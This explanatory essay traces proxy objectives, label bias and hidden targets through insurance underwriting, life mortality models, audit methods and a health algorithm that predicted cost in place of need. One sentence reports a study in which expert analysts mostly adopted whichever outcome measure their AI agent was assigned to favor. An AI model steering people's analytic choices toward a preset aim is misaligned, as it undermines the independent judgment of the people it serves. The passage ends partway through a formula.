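# How automated insurance underwriting exposes proxy objectives and hidden optimization targets

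## What do insurance models predict, and what are they meant to achieve?

Underwriting means deciding whether an insurer will cover a customer and on what terms. Automated underwriting leaves much of that work to statistical models, and insurers now use similar models for other tasks, from choosing whom to advertise to to handling claims. The NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, told the New York State Assembly that artificial intelligence had been adopted or was planned by about 92 percent of surveyed health insurers, 88 percent of car insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers. These figures overstate current use because they include plans. A 2022 survey of car insurers also found 88 percent, and Hilton reported in *NAIC survey* that this included companies that only planned to explore the technology. Among the 193 respondents, claims were the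 most common use, followed by marketing and fraud detection. Only a minority used it for underwriting or for rating, which means setting prices.

A model can only optimize a quantity that somebody has recorded, such as the cost of past claims or the number of customers who renewed. The *intended goal* is what the insurer says the model is for, such as charging each driver fairly for risk. A *proxy objective* is a recorded quantity that the system optimizes in place of that goal. A *hidden optimization target* is an aim that shapes the outputs but that the company does not disclose to either the people affected or those who oversee the system. Insurance is useful for studying proxy objectives and hidden targets, partly because regulators often require insurers to justify their prices in filings.

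### One car policy, from advertisement to claim

Ana, an invented driver, has a five-year-old car and one accident on her record. Before she asks for a quote, a marketing model has estimated how likely people like her are to respond to an advertisement and buy. The insurer tracks its marketing success by the close ratio, the share of quotes that customers accept. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, gives the example of an insurer that issues 300,000 quotes in a month and sells 60,000 policies, a close ratio of 20 percent. Marketing aims also shape the quote. An insurer that wants customers to carry a $500 deductible (the part of a loss they pay themselves) can use that deductible in the first quote, so that a $250 deductible then looks like a price increase.

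The next step is underwriting, where the insurer's guidelines determine whether it accepts applicants, declines them or refers them to a senior underwriter. A household with two losses in the past twelve months, for example, might be declined or referred. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) contrasts the yes-or-no response that suits this step with pricing, where the model predicts a count of claims or a sum of money. But guidelines can also steer Ana to a particular company within an insurance group, one that sells similar cover at a higher price to drivers it regards as high-risk, so a decision called underwriting may really be about price. Insurers generally keep these guidelines in a proprietary manual, separate from the rating manual.

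Once the insurer has accepted Ana, a rating model predicts what her claims will cost. The usual method splits the prediction into frequency, the number of claims per car per year, and severity, the average cost of a claim. Their product is the *pure premium*, the expected claims cost of a policy. Werner and Modlin work through a case with 2,000,000 units of exposure (for a car insurer, typically one car for one year), 100,000 claims and $300 million in losses:

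pure premium = frequency × severity = 5% × $3,000 = $150

Expenses and profit turn this into a price. Rent and salaries stay roughly the same whatever the premium, but an agent's commission is a percentage of it, which is why the formula in *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations*, part of an open actuarial textbook, has a division in it:

premium = (pure premium + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

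In an invented example, a policy has $150 in expected claims and $10 in fixed expenses, and the insurer sets aside 15 percent of the premium for variable expenses and 5 percent for profit. The premium is then ($150 + $10) / 0.80 = $200. Of that, $150 goes to claims, $40 to expenses and $10 to profit.

The $150 is an average. Rating factors such as age, model year and accident history move it up or down for each customer. If drivers with Ana's record cost a fifth more than average, her pure premium is $180 and the formula gives $237.50.

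Nobody can check that $180 against Ana herself, because in any given year she either has an accident or doesn't. Denuit and colleagues write her true expected cost as M and treat it as purely conceptual. An insurer can estimate μ(X) = E[Y | X], the average claims Y of people who share her recorded characteristics X. Its most accurate internal estimate of μ(X) is the technical premium, and the commercial premium is what it charges for the cover, before expenses. Denuit and colleagues treat the technical premium as a prediction and the commercial premium as a decision, and the two can differ for good reasons. In the European Union, for example, a driver's sex generally affects the technical premium but is not allowed to affect the commercial one. Their mathematics assumes that commercial premiums vary only with risk, but real ones may vary for other reasons. In price walking, for instance,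 an insurer raises a customer's price at successive renewals because the customer stays.

That possibility arises a year later, when Ana's policy comes up for renewal. A *demand model* estimates how likely she is to renew at each price the insurer might offer. Product managers and marketing departments closely watch the retention ratio, especially after a rate change. This ratio is the share of customers invited to renew who do so, which is 85,000 out of 100,000 in Werner and Modlin's example.

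If Ana renews and then has a collision, models may route her claim, estimate its cost or score it for fraud. *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024) describes an example fraud model that runs thirty days after the insurer first hears of a loss and flags the 1 percent of claims most likely to lead to a fraud investigation. Of the flagged claims, 8 percent lead to one, compared with 1 percent of all claims. The model therefore does much better than chance, but more than nine in ten of the claims it flags never lead to an investigation.

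### Training, labels and objective functions

During *training*, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs are as close as possible to the outcomes in past records. Each recorded outcome is called a *label*. The *objective function* is the formula that measures how close the outputs are to the labels.

A common formula squares each error and adds up the squares. If the model predicts $180 for Ana and she makes no claim, she adds 180² = 32,400 to the total, and the program searches for the settings that make the total smallest. A different formula can produce a very different prediction from the same data and label. Suppose the model had to predict the same figure for every driver in the $150 example. The best figure under squared errors is the average, $150. If the formula adds up absolute errors instead, the best figure is the median, which is $0 because at least 95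 percent of those cars had no claim, and premiums based on that figure would bankrupt the company.

An overall accuracy score also doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. Leong and colleagues use a hypothetical from Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) in which there are equal numbers of men and women. A model that is right for 80 percent of each sex and a model that is right for every man and 60 percent of the women are both 80 percent accurate. A modeler who cares about the difference has to account for it in the objective function, for instance by penalizing unequal outcomes.

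Labels are harder to repair than formulas. The example fraud model uses "an opened fraud case" as its label, and Leong and colleagues note that some opened cases turn out to be honest claims, some fraud is never detected, and any bias in past practice passes into the model. The model therefore predicts which claims the insurer will investigate, rather than which are fraudulent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two reasons for using such stand-ins. Some targets, such as true criminal behavior, cannot be observed. Others, such as detailed health needs, could be measured in principle, but practical barriers prevent anyone from collecting the data. When a stand-in introduces systematic error, the error is called *label bias*. Better prediction does not remove it, because a model can predict recorded outcomes accurately and still estimate the wrong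 quantity, as *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) points out. One of the paper's examples is a health-care algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for need.

Pricing models have less of a proxy problem than most models in the insurance pipeline because they predict claims cost, which is close to what a cost-based premium should reflect. Leong and colleagues see little room for a different label in pricing, but much more in claims and marketing. As an example of what changing the label can do, they cite Elzayn and colleagues (2023), who studied models that select US taxpayers for audit. Disparities between groups shrank when the model predicted how much money people had failed to report instead of whether they had complied. Analysts sometimes choose what to measure with help from AI. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert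 analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor.

### Four places where aims come apart

Suppose an insurer launches a safe-driver discount. It wants to charge people according to how dangerously they drive, but its model is trained to predict claims filed within a year. A driver who scrapes a gatepost and pays for the repair without filing a claim is recorded as safe, while a careful driver who claims for hail damage is not.

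Even if the insurer had a perfect label that recorded every dangerous maneuver, its decision rule could still fail to serve the goal. If the discount goes to everyone with a predicted cost under $150, a driver at $149 gets all of it and a driver at $151 gets nothing, though no model could reliably tell them apart. The company might also quietly withhold the discount from people who would renew anyway. Retention would then be a hidden optimization target, and an auditor who examined only the risk model would find nothing wrong.

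Incentives can also undermine a sound rule. Insurers typically pay agents a percentage of the premiums they bring in, and some adjust it for the volume or quality of the business. An agent who needs the sale has a reason to understate Ana's annual mileage to get her the discount. If enough agents do this, the discount goes to people who drive no more safely than anyone else.

The mileage trick is a small example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Actuaries have long designed around this problem. According to *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations*, miles driven might capture a car's exposure to accidents better than years insured, but insurers typically avoided it because it was hard to establish when the policy was sold and could be manipulated. Devices that record mileage have made it usable in some markets. Goodhart's law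 does not explain every failure here, because the driver who paid cash for the gatepost was not gaming the measure, and the label was wrong before anyone had a reason to respond to it.

The word "proxy" has two meanings here that are easily confused. A *proxy objective* is an outcome that a model predicts in place of the intended one, such as claims filed instead of dangerous driving. A *proxy variable* is an input that stands in for another characteristic, as area can for race. Karanai Margan's *Unmasking Hidden Bias* lists zip code, education, occupation and credit score as inputs that lawmakers have restricted because they considered them indirectly discriminatory. An insurer could remove all four and still predict the wrong outcome, or predict the right outcome partly from zip codes that track race.

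Technical writing often blurs the distinction. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies "proxy" both to outcomes that reasonably stand in for an unobservable target and to a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, that an algorithm should not predict. A badly chosen label can also cause the harm people usually expect from a badly chosen input. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that label puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

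### What the law asks of a rate

Legislatures set part of the goal. After the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, every US state adopted rating laws for fire and casualty insurance, and most followed model bills whose core requirement was that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

The *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026) from NCOIL, a council of state legislators, defines the three terms. The act, which NCOIL readopted in July 2026, is a template with no legal force until a state enacts it. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-term profit. It is inadequate if it is unreasonably low and either endangers the insurer's solvency or threatens competition. It is unfairly discriminatory if the insurer cannot justify it actuarially. Even an actuarially justified rate is unfairly discriminatory if it rests on proxy discrimination,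 which the act limits to intentional cases. The act also provides that a rate in a competitive market cannot be found excessive, and it lists 17 states whose laws have the same rule. In those states, a price far above Ana's expected cost is not legally excessive as long as the market counts as competitive.

Definitions of an unfairly discriminatory rate differ. Under Pennsylvania's casualty statute, which the Society of Actuaries (2016) quotes, a rate qualifies only if, within practical limits, it clearly fails to reflect differences in customers' expected claims and expenses. The NAIC's definition, as Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias*, covers charging different prices to people of the same rating class and hazard, as well as differences that lack actuarial support. Miller (2009), in *Disparate Impact and Unfairly Discriminatory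 Insurance Rates*, argues that the phrase has always been about cost, and that a rate's disproportionate effect on a group is a separate idea unrelated to cost. Colorado's later statute, which Leong and colleagues reproduce, also covers models built on outside consumer data that correlate with a characteristic such as race, if the negative outcome for that group exceeds what the underlying insurance practice, including losses, can reasonably explain.

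The statutes reflect different ideas of a fair price. Karanai Margan gives the actuarial one, under which the premium equals the insurer's expected payout and customers with the same risk pay the same. *Matching Rate to Risk*, from the insurers' trade association NAMIC, attributes that standard to insurance economists and mentions two alternatives, charging everyone the same price and charging according to ability to pay. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes a continuum from actuarial fairness to solidarity, in which some groups deliberately subsidize others. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating similar policyholders similarly, from group fairness, which means equitable outcomes across demographic groups.

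Ana owes $237.50 if the insurer prices by risk and $200 if it charges everyone the same. To price by her means, the insurer would need her income, which its claims records do not contain.

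## Do underwriting models learn from later claims or from past decisions?

Ana's car insurer can train its rating model on claims because drivers file so many of them. About 10 percent of drivers claim in a given year, whereas a life insurer can expect roughly one death in the first year for every 1,000 policies it issues, according to The Actuary's *Predictive Analytics in the Life Insurance Process* (2015). Life policies also often run for 20 or 30 years, so a life insurer has to wait a long time to record even a few deaths. Some life insurers instead used the underwriter's past decision on each applicant, which they already had on file, as the label. The article calls this a "proxy target variable".

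Underwriting models have been trained on past underwriting decisions since the first attempts. *The Evolution of Predictive Models in Life Insurance Underwriting* (Moore and Von Bergen, 2019) dates the first pilots to 2008. The consulting firm Deloitte's 2010 guide to building such models, which the Society of Actuaries (2018) reprinted, uses the underwriting decision as the target.

For most applicants, that decision is a risk class. Life underwriters traditionally add and subtract points for factors such as cholesterol, build, driving record and family history, and the total determines the applicant's class, which sets the premium. In a Deloitte survey of 15 life insurers cited by The Actuary, the median time to issue a policy was 30 to 35 days, and tests and records cost an average of $130 per applicant.

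Accelerated underwriting skips the blood and urine tests and the medical exam for applicants who look healthy without them. *Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) dates the first programs to 2012 and most of the others to 2017 and 2018. A program starts with data that arrives in minutes, such as prescription histories and driving records, and a waiver model then decides who must go on to the full process. The instant sources cost $1 to $30 each, compared with $40 to $135 for the slow ones, according to *Accelerated Underwriting and, Underwriting with Partial Information* (Apte and Ly, 2024). ThinkAdvisor's *When Accelerated Life Insurance Underwriting Makes Sense* (2022) says that accelerated underwriting should ideally lead to the same decisions as full underwriting. That standard makes agreement with the underwriter a proxy objective for the intended goal, which is to charge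 people according to how likely they are to die.

### Copying the underwriter

If an insurer trains a model on the risk classes that its underwriters gave 100,000 past applicants, the model gets a perfect score by assigning each applicant the class that the underwriter chose. The objective function doesn't depend on which applicants later died. Training can average out some of the underwriters' errors. If one underwriter is harsh and another lenient with similar applicants, the model fits something in between and can end up more consistent than either. But the model reproduces errors that the underwriters share. If the company's manual adds too many points for a condition that doctors now treat well, the model overcharges for it too. Moore and Von Bergen told an audience of actuaries and data scientists that the underwriting risk class "is a biased target".

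The quality of past decisions as a training target depends on the underwriters who made them. *Mortality Risk Prediction by an Insurance Company and Long-Term Follow-Up* (Sijbrands, Tornij and Homsma, 2009) followed 62,334 Dutch men whom an insurer's medical officers had sorted into five risk groups between 1962 and 1990. The officers predicted group death rates well. They expected the men in group 4 to die at two to four times the rate of men with no obvious risk factors, and the actual rate was 3.03 times that of group 1. They were much worse at predicting which individuals would live longer. Given two men picked at random, their prediction ranked them correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip and 60 percent for a simple count of each man's disorders and risk factors. A model that copied the officers perfectly would also have been right about 64 percent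 of the time.

There are still good reasons to train a model to copy past underwriting decisions. A risk class is available on the day the underwriter decides, while a death record from a 20-year study reflects the medicine of 20 years ago. Insurers also set prices using assumptions about how many people fall into each class, so a model that assigns people differently can make those prices inaccurate. In the use The Actuary described, the model would only suggest which applicants needed more tests, and a person would still make the final decision.

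### Waiting for the deaths

MassMutual, a large US life insurer, used deaths as the label to train its underwriting model. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, 2019) describes the model, which was built on 908,000 applications from 1999 to 2014. About 15,700 of the applicants had died. Most of the rest were still alive, so their lifespans were unknown, and an ordinary regression model, which needs a known outcome for every record, would not work.

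Survival analysis handles this. If T is the time until a person dies, the survival function is the probability of living past time t, and the cumulative hazard adds up the risk of death until then:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)  and  Λ(t) = −log S(t)

For someone with a 98 percent chance of surviving ten years, Λ(10) is about 0.02. MassMutual's model, a random survival forest, repeatedly splits the applicants into groups whose survival differs as much as possible and estimates Λ in each final group. For people who are still alive, the model uses the years the insurer knows they survived. The company then ranks each applicant's Λ(10) against those of people of the same sex, smoking status and five-year age band to produce a "life score" from 0 for the highest risk to 100 for the lowest.

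The company compared the model with its underwriters by assigning the same number of applicants to each class under both methods. If underwriters had offered the best class to 50 of 100 nonsmoking women aged 35 who applied in 2005, the 50 women with the highest model scores went into the model's best class. Over 15 years, the model's best class would have had 6 percent fewer deaths than the underwriters' best class, while a class filled at random would have had 57 percent more. The company's own staff ran this simulation on past applicants, but unlike a comparison of risk classes, it tested the model against deaths.

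The cases where the model and the underwriters disagreed are more informative than the average. Maier and colleagues adjusted death rates for age, sex, smoking and time since application, and set the rate in the underwriters' best class at 100. The rate was 226 for people in that class whom the model would have rated worse than standard. The underwriters also caught risks the model missed, since people they had rated worse than standard but the model would have put in the best class had a rate of 177. The underwriters could see prescription histories and driving records, which the model did not use. A model trained to copy the underwriters could not have identified the first group, and replacing the underwriters with the model would have put the second group in the best class. MassMutual kept thousands of medical and financial rules alongside the model, and these can lower the class it recommends.

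Past decisions still shape the deployed system. It ranks applicants using data on deaths, but its designers set the cutoffs between classes so that the share of applicants offered each class matched the company's historical rates, because the company's pricing assumptions depended on those rates. They could instead have set the cutoffs to reach a chosen level of mortality.

Apte and Ly, who work at the reinsurer SCOR, reject past underwriting outcomes as labels for a waiver model because training on them would bring back the old rules. They train one survival model on the instant data and another on blood tests and exams. They run both on a small sample of recent applicants, mark those the models put in different classes, and train the waiver model to predict these disagreements. In their simulations, this worked better than relying on the instant data alone. It also helped when the instant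 data was noisy, which matters because applicants misstate their weight and smoking.

An insurer can also train a model to maximize profit rather than to predict deaths or reproduce past decisions. *Advanced Insurance Risk Modeling for Pseudo-New Customers* (2026) tests a classifier for people with no history at the company, tuned to maximize expected profit while limiting how many customers it excludes. Such a model might reject an applicant of average risk who would earn the company little. If the insurer told applicants that it judged only their risk, profit would be a hidden optimization target.

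### What an audit compares

Few customers of accelerated programs have died, because most of the programs are new and their customers are disproportionately young and healthy. Insurers therefore check the programs with two kinds of audit. In a random holdout, the insurer picks some applicants who qualified for the shortcut and sends them through full underwriting anyway. In a post-issue audit, it reads the customer's medical records after making an offer.

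Seeman and Herzog, of the reinsurer Munich Re, pooled audits of more than 33,000 people from 30 programs. The auditors chose the same class as the accelerated process 81 percent of the time. The disagreements ranged from small differences between good classes to cases where full underwriting would have declined the applicant. Seeman and Herzog used these disagreements to estimate *mortality slippage*, the extra mortality an insurer takes on compared with full underwriting. The estimate was 12 percent in the holdouts and 15 percent in the post-issue audits.

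The holdout figure probably makes the programs look better than they are, because applicants can withdraw when they learn that they have to take a blood test. In a 2022 Munich Re survey, an average of 10 percent did. Munich Re's *Accelerated Underwriting* points out that people who knowingly misstated their health are more likely to withdraw, so the check misses some of the worst cases. Holdouts do catch smokers better than doctors' notes do, because laboratories test for a trace of nicotine that the notes may not mention. Across both kinds of audit, 40 percent of confirmed tobacco users had not disclosed their tobacco use. Slippage has risen in more programs than it has fallen in, and Seeman and Herzog suggest that people may misreport more as word spreads that they can avoid the tests, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

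None of these estimates uses actual claims. An auditor compares the model's risk class with the one from full underwriting, and an actuary looks up the mortality that the insurer expects in each. Because the audit checks the model against the same past judgments used to train it, it misses any errors the model has copied from them. If full underwriting is too lenient about some heart condition and the model has copied that leniency, the two classes match and the audit records no slippage.

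Even a correctly measured 12 percent might be a good bargain. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (Hu and Kocisak, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old man who buys a 20-year, $250,000 policy and is placed in the best class when he should have been standard. The mistake costs the insurer $69 in expected future claims, in today's money. If one case in five went wrong by that much, the average cost would be about $14 per customer, less than the cheapest of the slow tests that Apte and Ly list. The same mistake would cost more with older customers or larger policies.

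Hu and Kocisak argue that the right measure depends on why the insurer wanted the program. If it wanted to save on tests, it should compare the savings with the extra claims in dollars. If it wanted more sales, it can treat slippage as the cost of a promotion and accept it as long as the new business remains profitable. Two insurers could therefore use the same waiver model and let very different numbers of people skip the blood test.

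### The applicants who never became customers

Even a model trained on actual claims would have incomplete data, because an insurer sees claims only from people it has accepted. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision a model is supposed to improve also determines which outcomes get recorded.

A hypothetical life insurer has 10,000 applicants. Its underwriters accept 9,000, of whom 180 (2 percent) die within ten years, and refuse 1,000 whom they expect to die at a rate of 6 percent. If 300 of the people refused would also have died at a rate of only 2 percent, refusing them was a mistake. But the claims file would show 9,000 customers and 180 deaths whether the underwriters had wrongly refused 300 people, none, or all 1,000. A model trained to copy the underwriters would refuse all 1,000 and score 100 percent for matching their decisions.

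Now the insurer tries a new process that also accepts 9,000 people. It takes 300 whom the underwriters refused and refuses 300 whom they accepted. Whether this makes the business riskier depends on death rates that the company has to assume:

| Assumed death rate of the 300 newly accepted | Assumed death rate of the 300 newly refused | Deaths among the 9,000 now insured | Change from 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
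| 6% | 2% | 192 | +6.7% |
| 6% | 6% | 180 | 0 |
| 2% | 2% | 180 | 0 |
| 2% | 6% | 168 | −6.7% |

In the top row, the 8,700 people whom both processes accept account for 174 deaths and the 300 newcomers for 18. In the second row, the newly refused account for 18 of the original 180 deaths, which leaves 162 among the 8,700. The newcomers add 18, bringing the total back to 180.

The top two rows follow methods from *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (Hu and Pickett, 2026). Both methods assume that the underwriters were right about everyone they refused. When only the new process refuses an applicant, one method treats that person as an ordinary customer, and the other as a bad risk that the underwriters missed. Hu and Pickett find that wrongly accepted applicants are usually the largest source of slippage, and warn that insurers will misprice risk if they treat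 the estimates as certain. The bottom two rows do not assume that the underwriters were right, so the same decisions can make the new process look better than the old one.

Old claims files could show how the 300 newly refused applicants fared, because the underwriters would have insured people like them. Only outside records can show this for people the company turned away. MassMutual obtained such records, including deaths among applicants who never became policyholders. This is easier for life insurers, because deaths are registered whether or not the person had a policy. A car insurer receives no claims from drivers it refuses, so to learn about them from its own data, it would have to accept some on purpose and pay for their accidents.

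Imitation can make the gap harder to notice over time. One of Moore and Von Bergen's lessons is that changing the process changes the data. Once a model assigns most of the classes, the next model trains largely on the first model's decisions.

### A public benchmark with no deaths in it

The insurer Prudential Financial supplied a public dataset of 59,381 life insurance applicants for a contest on Kaggle, a website for modeling competitions. The dataset includes each applicant's body mass index, employment, family history and dozens of medical items. Its label is a number from 1 to 8, which RPubs' *Prudential Life Insurance Assessment*, an analysis of the contest data, describes as the final decision on the applicant's level of risk. The dataset doesn't record deaths or claims, so a model that does well on it is good at predicting Prudential's underwriting decisions.

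A May 2026 study used this benchmark to test fairness. According to the summary in Foxxe Labs' *Medical AI's Fairness Blindspot*, the researchers compared three methods that combine many decision trees. The most accurate, XGBoost, matched the label for 83.1 percent of applicants. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.624. Its decisions differed substantially more between BMI categories than between age groups.

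Foxxe Labs presents this as a dangerous blind spot in health insurance models, but the applicants wanted life insurance, and life underwriters use BMI on purpose. At MassMutual a high BMI rules out a preferred offer, and Maier and colleagues found that mortality rose steadily at higher values. Sijbrands and colleagues found no excess deaths among 1,471 Dutch men with a BMI above 30, but their margin of error ran from 27 percent fewer deaths to 49 percent more, so there could still be a real effect. A BMI gap might reflect real risk, or Prudential's underwriters might have penalized weight too heavily. Telling these explanations apart would require data on deaths, which this file doesn't contain, so a better model or fairness measure couldn't settle the question.

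### Who reaches the underwriter at all

The Prudential file includes only people who applied. Marketing affects who applies, and eligibility rules then remove some people before a pricing model is used. The American Academy of Actuaries' brief *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* (June 2026) describes how these steps affect pricing. An insurer can ask an online platform to find people who resemble its current customers, as with Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool. If few of those customers come from some group, few people in that group see the advertisement. The insurer then collects little data on them, and its price for them becomes less reliable. The location of an insurer's agents can have a similar effect.

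Eligibility rules work more directly. In the brief's sample guidelines for an invented home insurer, a house more than 50 years old needs proof of recent updates to its roof, wiring, plumbing and heating, and a roof more than 30 years old needs inspection or replacement. A cutoff that excludes older homes may remove many houses in minority neighborhoods from the insured pool, even though it looks objective. The company then records losses only for the houses that remain, so the selective labels problem occurs again, one step earlier. Munich Re's *The Impact on Relative Mortality and Prevalence From Triage* explains a similar effect in accelerated life underwriting, where the rules that send some applicants to the shortcut and others to full underwriting can change the mix of risks in both groups before anyone assigns a class.

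The Academy's brief also describes how insurers could get around restrictions on pricing. If a state bans a rating variable, an insurer may market less to the customers it now expects to misprice, or tighten its underwriting against them. Those customers would then find it harder to get cover, which could defeat the purpose of the ban. The brief identifies possible mechanisms but does not measure how often insurers use them. It treats a difference between groups as a reason to investigate, since the cause may be a real difference in risk.

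Newer tools raise the same question about labels. A model that scores roofs from aerial photographs might predict either the rating an inspector would give or later claims. An insurer that refuses to renew a policy because of a low score has evidence of future losses only if someone has checked the scores against claims. Even that check is incomplete, because the insurer stops seeing claims from the houses it drops. A language model that summarizes an applicant's medical records has a different label, since its basic training is to predict text. If the insurer tests the summaries by whether underwriters reach their usual decision after reading them, the standard is again the underwriters' past judgment.

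## What goes wrong when a health model predicts cost in place of need?

A life insurer may wait 20 years for the outcome it wants to predict, while a health insurer has a label within months because every visit, scan and prescription produces a bill. Bills cover every insured patient, in dollars and in much the same format, so spending is the easiest label in health care to work with. But many health models are meant to find people who need help, and a patient who needs a lot of care but doesn't get it may have low bills.

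Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, traced the consequences of predicting cost in place of need in a commercial algorithm that US health systems were already using. Tools of this type score about 200 million people each year, according to industry estimates. Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could check the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective function against medical records.

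### A care program with a cut-off

The algorithm selected patients for high-risk care management, a program that gives people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so a hospital wants to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without the program. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The developer then used future spending as a proxy for need, which was already a proxy for benefit.

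The sample came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 White patients. Of these patients, 71 percent had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. For each patient above the 55th, it sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the patient should join.

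The label was total medical spending in the coming year, and the algorithm predicted it well. Its scores had good *calibration* by race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Counting patients by race wouldn't have suggested a problem either. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the automatic cut-off, so they might even have seemed to benefit from the system.

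Medical records, however, showed that at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney function and anemia, and higher cholesterol. Using data from other studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30 percent difference in death rates.

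To measure how the gap affected the program, the researchers simulated a list without it. They kept replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No working model would achieve the full increase, because the swaps used patients' measured health, which a model has to predict.

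### Why accurate cost predictions ranked patients wrongly

Black patients cost more than White patients on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, and among those with the same specific illnesses, they cost $1,144 less. Black patients had lower spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

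Two hypothetical patients have the same four chronic conditions. One sees a specialist every few months and will have $12,000 in medical bills next year. The other can't get time off work, misses appointments and will have $10,200 in bills. A model that predicted both totals to the dollar would put the first patient ahead of the second in the queue for a nurse.

The paper lists several possible reasons for the spending gap. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, child care and time off work, even when they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently. Black patients also trust the health system less, which some researchers attribute to episodes such as the Tuskegee study. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was also Black. The paper does not determine how much each cause contributed, but this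 makes no difference to the ranking, because each of them lowers the label without lowering the need.

### Three labels, one set of inputs

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, using the same method and again leaving out race. They changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. They trained on two thirds of the patients and tested on the rest. The table gives results for patients each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

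| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did badly on the others, so a developer comparing their predictive performance could have justified choosing any of the three. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

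Doctors had the chance to correct the scores but mostly didn't, perhaps because they were reacting to a list the algorithm had already ordered. The patients who joined the program were 19.2 percent Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

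The developer could reasonably argue that the program was partly meant to save money. If so, future cost was close to the real goal, and it made sense to help patients who would cost a lot. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

The table shows that total cost was a poor label for saving money as well as for finding need, which counts against this defense even for a hospital that cares only about money. Care management can't save the cost of a planned operation. It works mainly by preventing crises that put people in the hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home, so the relevant column is avoidable costs. The total-cost model's top group accounted for 18.7 percent of those costs and the chronic-condition model's for 18.2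 percent. The model trained on avoidable cost reached 21.5 percent, and its top group's share of Black patients was one and a half times the total-cost model's.

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and got the same result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This test used historical data, and at the time of publication the developer was still working with the researchers on a version for a future release.

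### When more information makes a prediction worse

Replacing the label only works if someone has recorded a better one. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that when developers have only a biased label, giving the model more inputs can make its predictions worse. This contradicts the usual advice to include every available input, which assumes that training will ignore whatever doesn't help.

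Call the true outcome Y and the proxy Y′. In the hospital's case, Y is need and Y′ is spending. X stands for the inputs the model already has, such as diagnoses, and Z for an input the developer might add, such as last year's spending. The simple model predicts Ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X], the average spending of patients with the same diagnoses. The complex model predicts Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z], the average among patients who match on both. The theorem gives the difference between their errors, measured against need:

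E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

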